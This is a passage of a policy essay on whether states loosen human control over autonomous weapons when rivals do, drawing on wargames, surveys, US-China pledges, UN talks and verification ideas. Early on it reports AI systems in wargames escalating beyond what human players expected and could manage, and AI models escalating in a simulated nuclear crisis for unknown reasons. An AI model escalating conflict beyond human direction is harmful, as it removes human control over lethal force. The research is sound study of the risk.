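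The submarine's crew were the first people to die. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said of that moment, "It was a different game after that." She said the machines had escalated in ways the humans did not expect and could not manage.

The players sometimes signalled resolve by changing how much freedom their machines had. Rivalry can therefore also loosen human control without one side copying the other. A navy might switch its defences to automatic to deter an opponent, much as Brent Scowcroft saw some benefit in appearing irrational to the Soviets. The signal is useful only if the opponent notices and understands it, and in this game it seems to have had little effect.

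The Sasakawa article concludes that the allies' more cautious arrangement made them passive and let China decide when to escalate. This somewhat supports the second premise, that looser control brings an advantage. But China was trying to impose its will on the region, so it would probably have had the initiative under any system of control. Its AI's most distinctive idea, the one-ship blockade, failed, and the side that relied more on human decisions took the first lethal step.

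CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test from early 2023. Its 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised a fictional state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The designers randomly divided them into two groups, only one of which knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and government. The rival followed the same escalation script against both groups.

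The groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy or in how they judged the risk of nuclear war. After a large conventional attack, however, the players who did not know the rival's AI capabilities chose a significantly stronger conventional response. They hoped a forceful response would end the fighting and make up for what they did not know.

The results are too weak to count as evidence against the idea that AI creates a security dilemma, which is how CSIS presents them. With 14 or 15 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect a difference in a yes-or-no choice only if the groups differed by roughly 50 percentage points or more. The stronger response is consistent with a security dilemma, since secrecy about one side's software made the other side more aggressive. But the players were choosing how hard to strike, not whether a human had to approve each strike,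 so the game provides little evidence about copying a rival's threshold.

Other games do not show that machines consistently escalate more or less than people. *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) reports that in a simulated Taiwan Strait crisis, human players threatened force and launched cyberattacks, while AI recommended more defensive measures. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson had AI models play both sides of a border crisis between nuclear powers and concluded that nobody knows why such models escalate.

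### What the designers decide in advance

A war game can produce moves that its designers had not imagined, but its results are not evidence for the assumptions they wrote into the rules. If the designers let China delegate readily to machines, its machines will act freely in the game, whatever the real PLA would do. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* gives the example of a game that China always wins because it begins with China committed to war and fully mobilised and American forces out of position.

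The rules of a war game can also create the advantage from looser control. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues had to change the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. If such rules make an autonomous vehicle quicker to shoot, it will tend to win more fights, whether or not a real one would.

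Surveys have a similar limit, because the researchers choose what people hear about the rival. Their results are more useful for judging which arguments might persuade voters than for predicting policy. Horowitz thinks political leaders shape opinion on subjects like this one, so a rival's weapons may matter more as an argument officials can use than as a source of public pressure.

### Separating a stronger rival from a less restrained one

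None of these studies separates a rival's strength from its restraint. A better experiment would vary them independently. Participants would all command drones in the same battle, but each would read one of four descriptions of the enemy. Its drones would destroy either 30 or 60 of every 100 targets, and its officers would either approve each attack or let the drones attack without approval. The enemy would take the same time to attack in all four versions. Participants would then choose whether their own drones needed human approval to attack.

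The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share who choose to do without approval:

| | Enemy officers approve each attack | Enemy drones attack without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy destroys 30 of 100 targets | 20% | 25% |
| Enemy destroys 60 of 100 targets | 40% | 45% |

Here the enemy's strength adds 20 points and its looser control adds only five, so most of the pressure would remain even if the enemy were careful. If the two effects were swapped, they would support the fourth premise much better than any study has so far.

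The main difficulty is that people tend to assume a machine acting alone is faster. Researchers would need to tell participants the enemy's speed and later ask what they had believed about it. To reliably detect a ten-point difference between groups, they would also need about 400 people in each, and more for a smaller difference. Recruiting that many people is easy among the public but hard among military officers.

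Researchers could adapt existing studies to test how people react to a rival's autonomy. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (2025), Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer varied machine autonomy in three experiments with a representative American sample, and others could vary the enemy's autonomy in the same way. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 107 national security experts played out a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They chose whether a new AI weapon could fire automatically or only help with targeting, and later had to deal with a misfire. Researchers could repeat that game and randomly vary what players hear about how China controls its own version of the weapon.

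Participants could then learn in a second round that the enemy had gone back to requiring human approval for every attack, with no loss of strength. If they had copied the enemy's looser control but did not copy its return to human approval, even a brief lapse by one side could leave both with less human control.

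## What keeps states from matching a rival's looser control

A government that believes its rival has loosened human control can still choose not to do the same. The fifth premise is that no restraint is strong enough to keep it from following. The main possible restraints are commanders who want weapons they can predict and recall, laws and voters that hold someone accountable for mistakes, and agreements that assure each side that the other is keeping control.

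### Commanders who want to call a weapon back

Suppose an army launches 200 drones that can each search for two hours, and a ceasefire begins after 30 minutes. The army can order the drones home if their radio links work. Otherwise, any that have not found a target will keep searching for another 90 minutes, and the enemy may think the army has broken the ceasefire. The drones could also attack friendly troops who advance into the search area early.

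This objection does not depend on what the rival does. Bryan McGrath would have been just as reluctant to fire the anti-ship Tomahawk if the Soviet navy had owned a similar missile. Some officers also object on principle to delegating nuclear launch decisions to machines. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Maven project in its early years, is enthusiastic about military AI, but he wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that launch decisions should remain "the sole domain of human leaders".

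But a commander who wants predictable weapons doesn't necessarily want to approve each shot. A reliable enough drone would remove much of the objection to delegating, even if no one could stop it once launched. A commander may also come to think that human control is impossible in a fast enough war. According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces people a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar". Both are hypotheses, but an officer who believes them has a reason to prepare to fight with weapons that people can't call back.

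Russia's V2U drone is more troubling because recent versions apparently cannot be recalled. If it searches for targets only over Ukrainian-held ground, its mistakes kill Ukrainians, and the Russian officer who launched it has little reason to fear for his own men. Commanders' caution probably protects their own soldiers much better than it protects foreign civilians.

### Someone who has to answer for mistakes

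The law of war forbids a state to attack civilians even if its enemy does. Commanders can also be guilty of a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and did nothing. In principle, then, a state cannot justify loosening control by pointing out that its rival has done the same.

Applying this to a machine is difficult. Gerald Mako argued in his Lieber Institute article that deciding who is accountable becomes considerably harder when a system is highly autonomous but humans are still partly involved. A war crime usually requires intent, or something close to it, so an officer who launches a well-tested drone that unexpectedly hits a school may have committed no crime, while one who personally approved the same strike would have more to explain. The law could therefore give an officer who fears prosecution a reason to leave the choice to the machine.

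Legal restraint can also fail when both sides break the same rule. At Nuremberg in 1946, the judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the law of submarine warfare, but they did not base his sentence on that violation, partly because Admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that American submarines did the same in the Pacific. The rule was still law, but a rival's conduct had made it much harder to punish anyone for breaking it.

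Domestic politics may restrain a government more than foreign courts do. Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after the Minab strike, and senators from both parties backed a defence bill that would make human judgement a legal requirement. Neither step depended on Iran or China being careful. Even a one-party state may want a person to be responsible for an order, so that it has someone to punish if the order goes wrong. That would fit the PLA Daily's argument that only a commander can bear responsibility.

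But voters can also push states toward looser control. Many care more about their own soldiers than about foreign civilians, and in RAND's survey, acceptance of autonomous weapons rose sharply when an enemy was winning with them. Holding anyone to account also requires the facts, and nine months after Minab, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

### What the United States and China have promised each other

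On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary. China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China had declined to sign a declaration with similar wording at a conference in Seoul two months before the Lima meeting. The United States conceded little in Lima, since it had already made the same promise on its own in 2022.

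The pledge does not define the decision it covers. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) explains that a lot depends on how each state defines the process leading up to nuclear use. If software assessed the warning data, ranked the possible responses and left a president two minutes to choose one, a human would still have made the decision. For similar reasons, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that a human in the loop is not enough. One remedy, in Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, is to build automated "firebreaks" into command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead toward nuclear use. Another is to give up plans for prompt retaliation, so that the human has time to think.

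Both governments will probably keep the Lima pledge, because neither leader wants software to start a nuclear war. But they would probably have kept human control without the pledge, so their compliance is weak evidence that agreements restrain states.

Donald Trump's first meetings with Xi added little. When they met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth or hold follow-up talks, according to CNAS (2026). In Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke afterwards of setting up a "protocol". An earlier round of talks, in Geneva in 2024, had stalled because one side sent political officials and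 the other sent technical experts, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. At the White House in September 2026, Xi told Trump that the two powers had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans would always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI, short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Later in the interview Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) has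 all three versions.

China's public account is different. In Xinhua's Chinese report of the meeting, Xi said the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The report presents this as Xi's proposal, does not list it among the points the two sides agreed, and does not mention weapons or military decisions. The agreement it does record, which also appears in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Neither government seems to have published a joint text on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, nine days after the meeting, neither had explained how the understanding would work.

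Bessent's three versions would allow different things. The first, taken literally, covers every military decision an AI makes, including those of a ship's automatic defences, which neither navy is likely to give up. The second covers only "major" actions, a term he did not define. A missile strike on an air base is presumably major, but a drone picking out one truck or a network defence shutting down an intruder presumably is not. Yet a thousand such drones could destroy an army's supplies without any single attack counting as major. The third version is weaker still, because it covers only the launch of an operation. Once a general has ordered the thousand drones into the air, the software can choose every target.

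On that reading, the understanding forbids almost nothing that either military wants to do. It is also looser than what China has already promised on its own, because its defence ministry committed in its English statement in March to human control of all relevant weapon systems.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could define "major". As of 5 December, nobody had added to what Bessent said.

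### The UN talks and the 2026 declaration

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva for a review conference that many of them hoped would start treaty negotiations. Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

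Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, sides with the treaty's supporters but gives a detailed account of how they lost. The supporters began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had added alternatives to its main terms, including "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states would still negotiate an instrument under the draft, and it would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. States will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force they have not settled. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate (ICRC, 2026).

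Løvold says the United States also helped weaken the drafts, both in Geneva and at a meeting of experts in September. He does not describe China as a blocker. According to Mako, China says it supports a binding agreement when conditions are mature, meaning after states agree on definitions and scope, which is a position a state can hold for a very long time.

American officials who complain that rivals are unconstrained still oppose rules that would constrain them, arguing, as the 2021 AI commission did, that rivals would sign and then cheat. The argument is coherent, but rejecting the rules also leaves rivals with none to violate.

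Supporters of limits on autonomous weapons could negotiate a separate treaty, as states did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. A landmine is about the simplest weapon that attacks without a human decision, so their withdrawal is fairly good evidence that a state can abandon its own limits when a neighbour has none. But the five governments were also worried about the size of Russia's army, and might have wanted mines even if Russia had given up its own.

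Non-binding declarations have lost support too. In Seoul in 2024, 60 of roughly 100 countries present, including the United States, adopted a text on responsible military AI, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, Reuters reported. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Ukraine signed while at war with an enemy that had apparently already sent out drones nobody could recall, but the declaration put little constraint on Ukraine because it has no legal force.

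### Why nobody can check the setting

How much a pledge should reassure a rival depends on whether a state that meant to break it would sign anyway. Suppose American officials think there is a 30 percent chance that China will let its drones attack without approval. If China would sign a vague pledge whatever it planned, its signature tells them nothing and the estimate stays at 30 percent. Now suppose the pledge comes with inspections, which a sincere China would accept four times in five and an insincere one only once in five. If China accepts, the estimate falls to

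(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.10, or 10 percent.

In the two-state game, where a government cut its own control above 25 percent, only the second pledge would change its policy.

An inspection to verify human control of a weapon is hard to design. Two drones can have the same engine, camera, radio and warhead, and differ only in a line of software that makes one of them wait for an operator. An inspector could ask to read the software, but would have to be sure that it is the version in the weapon and that nobody will update it after the visit. The owner would also be showing a rival how its drones recognise targets, and so how to fool them.

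In his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy from 2021 to 2023, described two obstacles to building confidence between states. Military uses of AI are hard to identify, because the same software may run on civilian and military networks and a drone that uses AI looks much like one that doesn't. States may also refuse to be open enough to build confidence, because that openness could create security risks. Kahl still thinks some confidence-building measures are worth having.

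In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that weapons keep a sealed record of the human decision behind each attack. A state could compute a short digital fingerprint of each day's records and deposit it with a neutral body. If a drone later hit a fishing boat, the state would open the records for that attack, and anyone could check them against the fingerprint, which would no longer match if a single entry had been changed. The check would not show whether the record was true when it was made, since software can log an approval that no human gave, or whether the operator looked for ten minutes or clicked at once. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar who replied to Sisson alongside Kahl, made a related complaint that the human role in many systems is often only formal approval or symbolic oversight.

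Kahl suggested standard incident-notification procedures for contacting the other side when an AI-enabled system does something its owner did not intend. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes keeping the channel's task narrow. Officials would exchange the time of the incident, what it affected, how confident they were about who caused it, any signs of faked signals, and what they had done to contain it, but they would not use the channel to settle blame. This might well stop a malfunction from turning into a battle. However, a state could attack deliberately and then report a malfunction. The other side may also not answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

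The two militaries could share test standards by exchanging their testing principles and documentation methods, but not code. Better testing would reduce accidents on both sides, but it would also improve the rival's weapons, and more reliable weapons are easier to trust without supervision. Sun has since advised both countries to build on the principles they already share rather than rush into military technical cooperation, so Beijing may be reluctant.

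States could agree not to deploy armed drones without a radio receiver, to cap how long a drone may search, or to announce drone swarm exercises in advance. Outsiders could check some of this, since inspectors can examine hardware and satellites can see many exercises. But a drone with a receiver can still run software that doesn't wait for a message, and inspectors could not count drones built by volunteers in garages, as the early Molniya was.

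Kahl's most promising idea, which also needs the least inspection, is for the two countries to promise that a human must authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when fighters intercept a patrol aircraft or one ship shadows another. There is usually time for a human to decide, and a mistake could start a war, so each side would have good reason to keep the promise even if it doubted the other. The main exception is a ship's automatic missile defence, which a captain near a hostile fleet may want ready at all times.

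Agreements to keep human control are easiest to reach where each side would keep it anyway, so they change little. They would matter most for weapons such as drones that hunt vehicles, but inspectors could verify almost nothing about how those weapons are controlled.

### Answering a faster rival without copying it

A state can also respond to a rival's speed by making that speed less useful. CNAS (2023) listed three kinds of response to China: diplomacy, slowing China down, and responsibly managing one's own military AI. A state can do the last of these without any other state's agreement.

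Dispersal and decoys are the simplest example. Suppose an enemy's drones can make 60 attacks before the defender reacts, and the defender has 100 vehicles. If every attack destroys a different vehicle, the defender loses 60. If the defender adds 200 decoys that the drones cannot tell from real vehicles, a third of the attacks will hit real vehicles and it loses about 20. The enemy's software chooses targets as quickly as before, but a human who took longer might have spotted the decoys. The defender has to build and move the decoys, and the enemy will try to train its software to recognise them.

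An army can also limit automation to its defences and still require a human to approve strikes on people. Automatic defences can be dangerous too, as the Patriot crews found, and can run out of ammunition when attacked by very cheap drones.

Better communication links help human operators keep pace with a rival's more autonomous weapons. Flying a drone by hand requires continuous video, but approving an attack may need only one picture and a short reply. Over a poor link that carries 10 kilobits a second, a 50-kilobyte image takes about 40 seconds to send, and the reply takes almost no time. A drone could therefore navigate on its own while its link is jammed and ask for permission to attack during a brief gap in the jamming. This fails if there is no gap, or if the target leaves within the 40 seconds. Adding operators also helps, since ten people can approve in four minutes what would take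 one person 40 minutes.

A state has less need to match a rival's looser control if its nuclear forces can survive a first strike. A leader who could still retaliate with submarines does not have to decide in two minutes, however quickly the enemy's computers work. Submarines would become a less reliable safeguard if AI made them easy to find, as some Chinese analysts fear.

The main argument against all of these options is cost. If a better communications link added $500 to the price of a drone, fitting it to 100,000 drones would cost $50 million, and the army would still have to train the operators. A single software update might be enough to let the same drones attack without human approval, and an army that is losing a war could send it out overnight.
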